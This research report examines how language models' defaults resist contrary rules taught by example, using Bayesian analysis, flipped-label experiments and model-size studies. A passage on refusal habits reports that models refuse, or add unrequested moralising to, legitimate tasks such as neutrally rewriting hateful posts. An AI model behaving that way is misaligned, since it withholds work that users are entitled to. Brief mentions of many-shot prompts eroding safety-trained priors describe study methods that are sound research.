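# How Language Models' Moral and Social Defaults Resist Contrary Rules Taught by Example

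## What does it mean for a model's defaults to resist a rule shown in examples?

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. A user who wants film reviews sorted can paste in a few labelled examples, each a review followed by the word "positive" or "negative", then add a new review for the model to label. Sometimes the examples contradict the answers the model would have given without them. The model may then adopt the rule behind the examples, or it may resist the rule, either by wavering or by answering as it did before.

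The answers a model gives without examples come from its training. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. This produces a base model, which does little else but continue text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that a base model treats even an instruction as a passage to complete. All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. Many developers then ask people to compare several answers to the same prompt, train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Safety training rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and expressing approved values.

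Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many different characters during pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

### Examples, labels and defaults

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, write the procedure down compactly. Let D be the set of labelled examples and x the new case. The prompt c(D, x) lists every example as an input followed by its label, then gives x with the label left blank. The model's answer is the label whose written form has the highest probability at that point:

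f(x; D) = the label y that maximises p( v(y) | c(D, x) )

The term v(y) is the word that stands for the label. An experimenter can write the same category as "negative", "0" or "foo", and much of the research on resistance depends on changing only that word.

With no examples in the prompt, the formula gives the model's default, or prior. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, call this the "pre-training preference". That name fits a base model, but a post-trained model's default reflects both pre-training and post-training, and we can't separate their effects from this measurement alone.

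*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two purposes for giving a model examples. In capability elicitation, the examples draw out something the model can already do, such as translating or recognising a favourable review. In-context steerability is the ability to shift answers to fit information the model could not have had beforehand, such as one person's tastes. Teaching a private rule of conduct requires steerability, and the model's defaults, which help with elicitation, may be what the examples have to overcome.

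### A site that removes thank-you notes

Suppose a question-and-answer site removes posts that add no information. The operator wants a model to screen posts and puts a few past decisions in the prompt as examples. "Thanks so much, that fixed it!" is labeled "violation", and "This is wrong, line 3 fails" is labeled "allowed". The other examples follow the same pattern.

The rule resembles real ones. Stack Overflow's *Why and how are some answers deleted?* lists "thanks!" responses among those that may be deleted because they do not answer the question. *How to Say Thanks in an Answer* (2011), an earlier post on the company's blog, explains that the sentiment is fine, but users can already express it by voting, and thousands of thank-you "answers" were clogging the system. For comments on posts, Meta Stack Exchange's *How do comments work?* encourages constructive criticism but rules out compliments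 and criticisms that add nothing new. Its examples are "great answer" and "this is bad", so the rule applies to both friendly and hostile comments.

A model that judges messages by politeness by default would get both of the operator's examples wrong, because the thank-you note is courteous and the remark about line 3 is curt. The site's rule is therefore mildly counter-normative, since it rejects a message that people would normally approve of and allows one they would find a little rude. The rule is a useful case because it harms nobody, so preventing harm cannot explain why a model resists it.

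### What resists

Three different things can hold a model to its default here.

One such default is the familiar meaning of a label word. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) calls the associations that words such as "positive" carry from pretraining "semantic anchors". In his inverted prompts, the instruction still asks for the sentiment of a review, but every favourable review in the examples is labelled NEG. To follow the examples, a model has to use the label to mean the opposite of what it usually means.

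Another default is a learned moral or social judgment, in this case that thanking people is good behaviour. Such judgments can come from pretraining text or from the people who rated answers in post-training. Barolo warns that post-training pulls a model towards its annotators' preferences and cultural norms, and that researchers who use the model to label data can carry those values into the labels. The judgment does not depend on the label words, so a model could sort posts by courtesy just as well if the labels were "foo" and "bar".

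The last is a trained habit of refusing or objecting. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, write that responses in safety-training data usually consist of a stock sentence declining the request, followed by a rationale. They argue that the stock sentence becomes tied to the surface wording of harmful prompts, so a question about how to blow up a balloon can trigger the response meant for a question about blowing up a house. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, study models asked to rewrite hateful posts in neutral language, which is a legitimate task. They count a full refusal when the model declines, and a partial refusal when it does the task but adds unrequested moralising. A model screening posts for the site could do either when it receives an abusive one.

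Refusals are easy to miss because common scoring methods leave them out. Krishna Kumar drops any output that matches no label before computing his figures. Kossen and colleagues read the probabilities of the label words, so the model never generates a response that could contain a refusal. Both methods are sensible for classifying film reviews, but in a moral test they could make a model that mostly objects appear to comply, unless the experimenter counts refusals separately.

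The meaning of the label word is harder to separate from the moral judgment, and this matters because much of the evidence comes from tasks with no moral content, such as labelling the sentiment of reviews. Calling a glowing review "negative" misuses the word, but a thank-you note can correctly be called a "violation" if a site's rules forbid it. Results from sentiment tasks are therefore evidence about moral rules only by analogy. A model that will not relabel reviews might still follow an unusual rule of conduct, and one that relabels them easily might still judge courtesy by its usual standards.

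### Three readings of the same few examples

The operator knows what the examples mean, but the model has only the posts and their labels, which fit at least three explanations. The labels may be swapped, so that "violation" marks posts that would normally be allowed. The rule may be that posts must add information. Or whoever labelled the examples may have made mistakes, in which case it makes sense to ignore the labels and judge as usual.

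Si and colleagues built an experiment around this sort of ambiguity. They showed a model 16 examples in which two features of the text, h₁ and h₂, both predicted the label perfectly. For instance, if the examples were favourable film reviews and unfavourable restaurant reviews, the label could track either the sentiment or the subject. They then tested the model only on cases where the features disagreed, such as favourable restaurant reviews, and recorded how often its answers matched each feature. With two labels, the proportions add up to one, and 0.5 means the model favours neither feature.

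The same method works on the site's rule. The most useful test case is a purely abusive post, such as "You are an idiot." If the labels are swapped, the post is allowed, because ordinary judgment would condemn it. If posts must add information, it is removed, because it contains none. It is also removed if the labeller was careless and the usual standard still holds. A new thank-you note can separate these last two readings, because it would be removed if posts must add information but allowed under the usual standard.

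| New post | Labels are swapped | Posts must add information | The labeller made mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot." | allowed | violation | violation |
| "Thank you, you saved my day!" | violation | violation | allowed |
| "Thanks! On version 4 you also have to restart the server." | violation | allowed | allowed |

Only the information rule calls for removing both of the first two posts. Removing anything that contains the word "thanks" would also fit the examples, and the third post, which is both polite and useful, guards against that shallower rule. A model using the keyword would allow the insult, but so would a model that had swapped the labels, so allowing the insult does not show which of the two the model was doing.

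For this reason, following flipped labels does not by itself show that a model has learned a norm. The model can judge each post by its usual standard of politeness and then write the opposite label. Learning the site's rule means grouping posts differently, with the insult and the thank-you note in the same category. An experiment that flips every label and tests on more posts of the same kind cannot distinguish learning the rule from reversing the usual judgment.

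Keeping the default is not always a failure. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) points out that the model is still supposed to give the usual answers in experiments with random labels, but to infer the new relationship in experiments with flipped labels. A model that ignores odd-looking labels would do well on the first and badly on the second. Each design rests on an assumption about what the examples are for, which a real operator has to convey to the model somehow.

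### Flipped labels

In the flipped-label design, the experimenter takes a task the model can already do and systematically swaps the labels in the examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this on film reviews, financial news, hate speech and other material, with 16 examples per label. They varied the share of swapped labels from none to all. On a task with two labels, if the labels are swapped on a random half of the examples, the examples no longer show which label goes with which kind of text.

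They kept the ordinary labels as the correct answers for the test cases, so a model that follows the flipped examples scores badly. If it classifies 80% of the cases correctly with normal examples and then reverses every answer, its score falls to 20%. Kossen and colleagues score against the flipped labels, so the same behaviour scores 80%. Anyone comparing the two bodies of work has to check which labels each one counts as correct.

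Krishna Kumar reports accuracy against the ordinary labels and "prompt alignment", the share of answers that match the flipped labels. Both are informative, but his main measure, the "semantic override rate", is zero for any model. It counts answers that match both the ordinary label and the flipped label, and no answer can do that because the flip changes the label of every case.

### Arbitrary labels

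The arbitrary-label design replaces the familiar labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" for favourable reviews and "bar" for unfavourable ones. The model can no longer rely on a label's meaning and has to infer from the examples which texts go with which label.

Choosing neutral labels takes care. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, noticed that even the digit "0" carries a negative association, presumably because of how people use it in writing. They therefore randomly reassigned symbols to categories for every prompt and removed any wording that named the task. They wanted to separate task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the general look of the inputs and labels and applies what it already knows, regardless of which label is paired with which input. In task learning,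 it uses those pairings to learn a new mapping. A model that recognised "content moderation" in the site's examples and applied the usual standards of politeness would be doing task recognition.

When the thank-you notes are labeled "foo" and the curt corrections "bar", the model's label for the insult again indicates how it has grouped the posts. "Foo" suggests that it has grouped them by whether they inform, and "bar" that it has grouped them by tone. But the arbitrary labels also remove the conflict with the model's default, because nothing in the prompt now labels gratitude a violation. A model could sort every post correctly under "foo" and "bar" and still decline to condemn a thank-you note once the ordinary words came back. Success with arbitrary labels shows that the model can find the distinction, but only the evaluative words can test whether it will apply that distinction against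 its default.

### Neutralising and overriding

A model can also give up its default without adopting the new rule. Wei and colleagues distinguish removing a prior, where accuracy on the ordinary labels falls to the level of guessing, from overriding it, where accuracy falls well below that level. This report calls these neutralising and overriding a default. Suppose a model agrees with conventional judgments on 90 of 100 posts, half of them conventionally acceptable, and then sees examples with every label flipped. If it still agrees on 70, the examples have weakened the default. At 50 they have neutralised it, and at 20 they have overridden it. A neutralised model is useless to the site's operator because it removes about half of the thank-you notes. A model's size and post-training both affect how far its agreement falls.

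A model can score 50% for different reasons. It may be undecided about every post. It may answer "violation" to everything, which is right half the time on a balanced test. Or it may confidently follow the new rule on half the posts and its default on the rest. Kossen and colleagues therefore look at probabilities as well as final answers. One of their measures is entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly over the labels. For two labels, it is 1 bit at an even split and about 0.47 bits when one label has a probability of 90%. High entropy on each post would suggest indecision, while low entropy would suggest one of the other two patterns. Probabilities also show changes that accuracy misses. For example, the examples in the prompt may lower the probability of "allowed" for a thank-you note from 95% to 55%, which is a large change even though the answer is still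 "allowed".

Small tests also add noise. Wei and colleagues used 100 test cases per dataset. A model that was guessing would score within about ten points of 50% nineteen times in twenty, so a score of 43% on one dataset is no evidence of an override. The margin shrinks to about four points when scores are averaged over the six two-label datasets in their flipped-label experiment.

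## How many examples should it take to overturn a default?

A model that keeps its default after one contrary label may be right to do so, since the label could be a mistake. To call a model resistant, we need to know how far the examples should have moved it. We can work this out with Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising beliefs given new evidence.

Take two hypotheses about the site that removes thank-you notes. Under S, the usual standard, moderators judge posts by courtesy. Under R, the new rule, posts must add information. After n labelled examples, the odds on R are:

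P(R | e₁, …, eₙ) / P(S | e₁, …, eₙ) = P(R) / P(S) × P(e₁ | R) / P(e₁ | S) × … × P(eₙ | R) / P(eₙ | S)

P(R) and P(S) are the probabilities of the two hypotheses before any examples, and their ratio is the prior odds. The label on the i-th post is eᵢ. P(eᵢ | R) is the probability of that label if R is the rule, and P(eᵢ | S) is its probability under the usual standard. Their ratio, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better R predicts the label than S does. The left-hand side is the posterior odds, and odds of o to 1 correspond to a probability of o / (1 + o). Multiplying the ratios assumes that labelling errors are independent, meaning that one wrong label does not make another more likely.

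### The numbers for the thank-you rule

Suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 against the new rule, and any label has a 5% chance of being wrong. The label "violation" on a thank-you note then has a 95% probability under the new rule and 5% under the usual standard, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the new rule by 19. One such case raises the probability of the new rule from 1% to about 16%. A second brings the odds to 361 to 99 in favour, or about 78%, so two cases are enough to overturn the default.

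If 30% of labels are wrong, each contrary case multiplies the odds in favor of the new rule by only 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. Starting from odds of 99 to 1 against it, the new rule has a probability of 41% after five cases and 62% after six. With prior odds of 9,999 to 1 against it and the same error rate, the rule needs eleven cases to pass 50%. In general, if ε is the chance of a wrong label, the number of contrary cases has to exceed ln(prior odds against the rule) / ln((1 − ε) / ε).

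| Chance that a label is wrong | Each contrary case multiplies the odds by | Cases needed from 99 to 1 | Cases needed from 9,999 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| 30% | 2.33 | 6 | 11 |
| 45% | 1.22 | 23 | 46 |

The count grows with the logarithm of the prior's strength, so a prior about a hundred times stronger only doubles the count here. Unreliable labels have a much larger effect, because the count rises without limit as the error rate approaches 50%, where labels carry no information.

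Only examples on which the hypotheses disagree count towards these totals. An insult labelled "violation" fits both the usual standard and the new rule, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A prompt with twenty examples may therefore contain only two that provide evidence against the default.

### A strong prior and distrust of the labels

Resistance can come from a strong prior or from low trust in the labels, where both terms only describe how the model's answers behave. The log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus a fixed amount for each contrary case, so they form a straight line when plotted against the number of cases. The prior sets where the line starts, and trust in the labels sets how steeply it rises. An experimenter can therefore tell which is responsible by recording the model's probabilities after zero, two and four examples, but not by only checking whether the model still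 gives its old answer.

If the obstacle is a strong prior, the operator can state the rule or explain why the site has it, which should raise the odds the model gives the rule before it sees any examples. If the model treats the labels as unreliable, it makes more sense to check them, remove mistakes and tell the model that moderators have reviewed each decision. In the case that needed six examples, cutting the assumed error rate from 30% to 5% reduces the number to two.

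More examples of the same kind cannot resolve some doubts about the labeller. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the labeller swapped the two labels throughout. Then even if the usual standard holds, there is about a 1% chance of seeing a long run of contrary labels. The run can multiply the odds in favour of the new rule by at most about 100, so a rule that starts at 99 to 1 against can only reach roughly even odds. The plateau that researchers have observed on flipped labels could therefore be reasonable in some cases. One insult labelled "violation" would raise the odds further, because a labeller who had swapped the labels would have marked it "allowed". With a 5% rate of ordinary errors, that example raises the probability of the new rule from about 50% to 95%.

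Apart from such systematic errors, the formula predicts that enough examples will overturn any default held with some doubt, provided that the labels are right more often than wrong and the examples keep favouring the new rule over its rivals. It also predicts that a model will never adopt a rule whose prior is exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any amount of evidence is still zero.

### Why a text predictor might follow Bayes' rule

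Nobody programs language models to multiply odds. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain how the behaviour could arise anyway. Documents tend to stay on one track, so to predict the next word of a biography it helps to work out that the text is a biography. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a document its concept. A prompt full of examples poses the same problem, and the model's prediction becomes an average over the possible concepts:

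p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The integral adds up what each concept would predict, weighted by how probable that concept is given the prompt. As the number of examples grows, more of the weight shifts to the concept that best explains them. The model is choosing among concepts it already had, even though it appears to be learning a task.

Xie and colleagues prove a version of this for artificial text generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. With unlimited examples, the model's predictions become as accurate as possible if two main conditions hold. The pretraining data must include the prompt's concept, and each example must give more information about that concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure.

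They also trained small models on text generated from five concepts. Accuracy improved with more examples, up to 64, and with longer ones. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training, which is roughly what would happen if those concepts had a prior probability of zero.

Longer examples help because the inputs, as well as the labels, carry evidence about the concept. But the evidence from the inputs could work against an unusual rule. Most pretraining text that looks like a moderation log presumably follows ordinary standards, so the format of the operator's prompt may favour the default before the model reads any labels.

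The proof covers a narrow case and, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. Testing whether real models behave this way requires examining their learning curves, which plot the probability of an answer against the number of examples.

### Fitting learning curves

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turn Bayes' rule into a formula for such a curve. The probability of the next example, after n examples from the same task, is:

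p(n) = [(P⁺)^(Kn+1) ρ⁺ + (P⁻)^(Kn+1) ρ⁻] / [(P⁺)^(Kn) ρ⁺ + (P⁻)^(Kn) ρ⁻]

Here ρ⁺ is the prior probability of the task that the examples illustrate, and ρ⁻ is that of its rivals. P⁺ is the probability of each example under the right task, and P⁻ is its probability under the rivals. K is learning efficiency, the number of ideal updates one example is worth. The posterior odds inside the formula are (ρ⁺ / ρ⁻) × (P⁺ / P⁻)^(Kn), which is the yardstick with K added. A strong default appears as a small ρ⁺, while distrust of the labels appears as a low K or a P⁺ close to P⁻. With K at 0.1, the thank-you rule would need 16 contrary cases instead of two.

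Arora and colleagues fitted this curve and three non-Bayesian ones to seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The tasks included reasoning questions, personality questionnaires and requests for harmful material. The Bayesian curve's average error was 16.3% of the mean probability. The other three ranged from 16.0% to 16.8%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian curve had a clearer advantage in a test on small models trained on artificial text. The researchers fitted each curve to the first 5% of the examples and predicted the rest, and the Bayesian curve's error was 4.9%, against 6.2% for the best alternative. Because other curves fit real models about as well, the researchers do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

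The fit is also much better on some tasks than on others. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, the error was around 1% on the personality questionnaires but 35% on the harmful requests, so the parameters are least reliable on the task where safety training matters most.

Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version had a lower fitted prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought the posterior close to its maximum. They take this as evidence that tuning changes the prior but not the model's knowledge of the task. However, on the psychopathy questionnaire, K also fell from 0.15 in the base model to 0.06 in the tuned one. K cannot be compared in isolation because the fitted example probabilities changed too, but tuning may have changed more than the prior.

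Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use a simpler formula. They gave models up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", with answers that fitted a particular persona. Three of the five main personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic. The other two subscribed to moral nihilism or believed that life has no meaning. The log odds that the model answers in character after N examples are:

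log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

The parameter b is the log prior odds, and the more negative it is, the stronger the default. The weight of the evidence is γ. The discount α allows for examples that add less and less as the prompt grows, and at α = 0 every example counts in full. The default loses its majority when the log odds reach zero, at

N* = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1−α))

Discounting the examples greatly increases the number needed to overcome a strong prior. Without a discount, the thank-you rule with 30% wrong labels needed six cases to overcome prior odds of 99 to 1 and eleven to overcome 9,999 to 1. With α at 0.5, a value chosen here only for illustration, it would need 30 and 119.

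Bigelow and colleagues also changed the models' internal activations directly, a technique called activation steering. In their formula, steering adds a term a·m to the log odds, where m is the strength of the intervention and a is its effect per unit. Steering moved the learning curves left or right, much as a change in the prior would. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on held-out data. The test was easier than that figure suggests. The researchers held out particular steering strengths, so the result does not show that a few examples can predict the effect of many. They also fitted averages over many prompts, which are smoother than a model's response to any one prompt.

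A model may need many examples because its default is strong or because each example is weak evidence, and one result from Bigelow and colleagues shows why these two explanations need separating. The narcissistic persona took more examples to establish than the others, and steering affected it less. They suggest that its examples may carry a weaker signal, which would explain the difference without an unusually strong default. They also tested flipped labels on financial news, a task with no moral content. Their formula still fitted well, with a correlation of 0.96, but the model needed substantially more examples than it did for the personas. The persona questions are closer to norms, although they test what the model itself would say, not how it would judge someone else's conduct.

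### Real models break the rules of consistency

The order of the examples makes no difference in the odds formula, because a product is the same in any order. But language models often respond to order. In the small models that Xie and colleagues trained, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points when the same four examples appeared in different orders.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test a requirement of Bayesian inference called the martingale property. Suppose a model sees 50 coin flips and then generates more. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so on average they should not change the model's predictions. Most models passed when they generated 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent at 100 flips. In some models, uncertainty also shrank more slowly with added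 data than Bayes' rule requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their evidence comes from models released by 2023, tested on coin flips, random numbers and artificial patient records.

Chlon, Sheaib and colleagues (2025) reply in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that a model's predictions can depend on the order of its examples and still be nearly as good as a Bayesian's. Averaging over several orders therefore gives a better measure of resistance, since a single prompt may make a default look stronger or weaker than it is.

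*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against the fitted priors. In its abstract task, inputs are positions numbered 1 to 16 and labels are 0 or 1. The familiar threshold rules give the label 1 to every position from some point upwards, while the unfamiliar interval rules give it only to positions within an interval, so the labels return to 0 near the top. The researchers compared pairs of prompts that every threshold rule explains equally well but that differ in their evidence for an interval. With three anomalous positions, 14 language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters shifted their predictions by only 9% to 43% as much as the ideal Bayesian. Even a Bayesian that gave the interval rules a prior of 0.5% would have made more than 80% of the shift.

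A small prior therefore cannot explain what these models did. Their predictions changed as if the threshold had moved, much like those of a learner with no concept of an interval, although the pattern had some effect on them. If something similar happens with moral rules, a model might respond to the thank-you examples by becoming a little stricter about courtesy in general, without giving any weight to the possibility that posts must add information. Li and colleagues did not test moral rules, so this is only an analogy.

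These failures may depend on whether a model can reason before it answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify invented proteins from experimental results. The prompt supplied the prior and all the relevant probabilities. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, newer models calculated the answer almost exactly in the simpler version of the task. But a moderation prompt doesn't supply these probabilities, so a model that can apply Bayes' rule when given them may still misjudge how far to trust a set of labels.

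The yardstick is still useful where models depart from it, especially for ruling out explanations. Li and colleagues also retrained small models on data without any interval rules, which cut the implied prior for those rules from 25% to about 1 in 25 million. In the thank-you example, with 5% wrong labels, six contrary cases would overcome even that prior. If a model kept its default after 50 such cases, a strong prior could explain this only if it favored the default by about 10⁶⁴ to 1. Much more likely, the model gives the labels little weight, discounts later examples, allows for systematic error or has no hypothesis that matches the new rule.

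## Do larger models give up their defaults more easily?

On ordinary classification tasks, larger models have usually moved further towards flipped labels than smaller ones. The main evidence comes from models released by 2022, which differed in ways other than size, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size. The first experiment on the question seemed to show that the labels had little effect on models of any size.

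### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples and replaced each label with one drawn at random from the task's labels. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets, but used only six of these for the two largest models. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

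Other changes to the examples often lowered performance more. When the researchers replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tested. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points in models that predicted the label directly from the text. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model what kind of text and which labels to expect. They suggested that the model "may ignore the task defined by the demonstrations" and rely instead on what it learned in pretraining.

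Random labels follow no pattern, so they give the model no rule to adopt in place of its default. Results with random labels therefore don't show that the operator of the question-and-answer site can't teach a new rule by example.

Results varied more when the labels were always wrong, which is closer to the operator's case. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong. MetaICL, a smaller model trained to learn from examples, still kept 92% of the benefit it got from correctly labelled examples. Min and colleagues suggest that this training had taught it to rely on the format of the examples and ignore which label went with which text.

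### Flipped labels across model families

Wei and colleagues tested consistent flips on five families of models. Four of the models were base GPT-3 models, with roughly 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Eight more came from OpenAI's InstructGPT and Codex families. OpenAI had not published their sizes, so the researchers assumed how they ranked by size. Google's PaLM came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each with an instruction-tuned counterpart called Flan-PaLM.

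The seven tasks were to classify the sentiment of film reviews and of financial news, tell subjective sentences from objective ones, sort questions by type, spot duplicate questions, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and detect hate speech in the ETHOS dataset. The researchers left question sorting out of the flipping test because it has six classes. Each prompt for the other six tasks held 32 examples. The researchers scored answers against the ordinary labels, so accuracy well below 50% indicates that a model has overridden its defaults.

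The accuracy of the InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% with every label flipped. If it had reversed all its answers, its accuracy would have been 9.7%, so it did not follow the new labels completely. The GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, so the examples neutralised their defaults without overriding them. Smaller models in the other families changed little and often stayed above chance. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but no Flan-PaLM model went clearly below chance.

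Wei and colleagues describe overriding a default as an ability that emerges with scale, but they do not classify models by parameter count alone. The largest GPT-3 model, davinci, has 175 billion parameters, yet they class it as "small" because it behaves like the small models. The claim that small models cannot override their defaults is therefore partly true by definition. The contrast between davinci and text-davinci-002 cannot be attributed to size either, because the researchers did not know how the two differed in training. The three PaLM models offer the cleanest comparison because they share the same training data and procedure.

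Results on a numerical task also suggest that something besides size matters. Wei and colleagues gave models example points, each labeled according to which side of a boundary it was on, and had them label new points. The strongest Codex model could do this when points had up to 64 coordinates, while the weaker ones dropped to guessing at about 16. Among the PaLM models, however, the version with 540 billion parameters did no better than the one with 8 billion.

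The results also depended on the task. When the labels were "subjective" and "objective", accuracy fell in every model, including the small ones, as more labels were flipped. Wei and colleagues could not explain this. The models may have a weaker default for these words because people seldom label sentences that way, but they did not measure its strength.

ETHOS is the task closest to a social norm. In many model families, larger models lost accuracy on it as the share of flipped labels rose, while smaller ones did not. This shows that size can help a model use a socially loaded word against its meaning, but doing so doesn't amount to adopting a different standard of conduct.

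### Failing to learn a rule and resisting it

A small model may keep using the ordinary labels because its default is strong, or because it cannot work out any rule from the examples. Arbitrary labels help distinguish these explanations because they don't conflict with the default.

When Wei and colleagues replaced the usual labels with "foo" and "bar", large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost much more. On ETHOS, with eight examples per class, the two weaker Codex models scored close to chance, while the strongest, code-davinci-002, scored above 80%. In the PaLM family, accuracy on ETHOS jumped between 8 and 62 billion parameters. Only the largest PaLM model did much better than chance at deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

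The weaker Codex models could not learn which label went with which comment even when the labels did not conflict with their defaults, so their failure to follow flipped labels on hate speech is weak evidence of how strong those defaults are.

Medium-sized models provide better evidence of resistance. Wei and colleagues put the two designs on the same scale by counting agreement with the flipped labels as correct. Models almost always did better with arbitrary labels than with flipped ones, and the gap was widest for medium-sized models. For text-curie-001, a medium-sized InstructGPT model, the gap was 74 points on film reviews. That model could tell from the examples which reviews belonged together, but it did not apply the grouping when the labels contradicted their usual meanings.

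The wording around the examples can also strengthen the default. Most of these prompts used the plain headings "Input" and "Output". When the researchers switched to headings that described the task, such as "Review" and "Sentiment", the smallest Codex model became worse at learning arbitrary labels on all three datasets they tried, while the largest barely changed. The researchers suggest that the familiar words led the small model to rely on its prior knowledge. A heading such as "Moderation decision" might cause the same problem for the site's operator, although the researchers didn't test one.

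### Recognising a task and learning one

The distinction between task recognition and task learning explains much of the disagreement between the random-label and flipped-label results. Pan and colleagues measured recognition with random labels and learning with arbitrary symbols. They tested base models from the GPT-3 family and Meta's LLaMA and OPT families on 16 datasets, some of which involved toxic language.

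Recognition barely improved with size. The smallest GPT-3 model, with about 350 million parameters, already scored around 10 points above chance after eight randomly labelled examples. Learning improved with size and, in the larger models, with more examples. With 16 examples, OPT-66B and davinci did as well when the labels were arbitrary symbols as when they were the correct ordinary labels.

Most of Min and colleagues' experiments used 16 examples and models with at most 13 billion parameters. At that scale, models mostly recognize a task they already know, so correct labels add little. Larger models gain more from correct labels but still nothing from random ones.

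Wei and colleagues found that davinci often lost more accuracy than smaller GPT-3 models when the labels became arbitrary, but Pan and colleagues found that it could score as well with arbitrary labels as with ordinary ones. The two groups used different datasets, prompts and symbols. Because davinci looked like a small model in one experiment and a large one in the other, neither experiment supports a precise size above which models can learn new labels.

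Larger size also helped less on harder tasks. Pan and colleagues found that larger GPT-3 models were better at learning arbitrary labels, but the gain was smaller when the labels stood for relations between sentences than when they stood for sentiment. The site's rule may be closer to the harder task, because deciding whether a post adds information requires more than noticing its tone.

Pan and colleagues add that large models might be matching new symbols to concepts they already have. A model could match "foo" to favourable reviews and then classify sentiment as usual. The thank-you rule requires a new grouping, and a test on film reviews cannot show whether size helps a model learn one.

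### A mathematical account of the size effect

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, try to derive the effect of size from a very simple model. In their first setting, each example consists of a list of numbers x and a numerical label y. A hidden rule w, which changes from prompt to prompt, produces the label as a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The model sees M examples and predicts the label of a new input, x_q:

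prediction = (1/M) × Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀ U x_q

The sum adds up the examples' labels yᵢ, each weighted by how closely that example's input resembles the new one. The attention weights in the matrix U determine what counts as a resemblance. The rank r of U is the number of independent directions in which the model can compare inputs, and Shi and colleagues use it as their measure of model size.

Inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The researchers prove that the best model of rank r uses only the r directions with the most variation. They compare the leading directions to informative words such as "positive", and the minor ones to words such as "even" and "just". A larger model gives the leading directions the same weights as a smaller one does, but it also uses more of the minor directions.

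They then add random noise with variance σ² to the labels in the prompt. If pretraining used long enough prompts, the expected squared error is approximately:

error ≈ ‖ξ‖² + (1/M) × [(r + 1)‖s‖² + r‖ξ‖² + rσ²]

Here s is the strength of the part of the hidden rule that lies in the directions the model covers, and ξ is the strength of the part that lies outside them. Both account for how much the inputs vary in each direction. The first term is the error from missing part of the rule, and it shrinks as the model grows. The bracketed term is the error from learning from a small, noisy sample. It tends to grow with r, because chance patterns can affect the prediction through each added direction.

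If the small model already covers the whole rule, ξ is zero and extra directions only do harm. A larger model with rank r′ then has an additional error of about:

(r′ − r) / M × (‖s‖² + σ²)

Suppose there are 16 examples, the ranks are 4 and 12, and the rule has strength 1. The larger model's additional error is 0.5 with clean labels and 1.0 when the noise has a variance of 1.

Shi and colleagues reach a similar result for a two-layer network, measuring size by the number of attention heads. In their task, the label depends on whether two hidden features agree. If two of eight features are important, the smaller network needs four heads and the larger one needs eight. The smaller network then lets through half as much noise, measured by the noise's expected squared magnitude.

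This explains why larger models might react more to irregular labels, but not why they would give up a default. Random noise differs from one example to the next and tends to average out, which is why the additional error shrinks as M grows. A consistent flip makes the same change in every example, so it does not average out this way.

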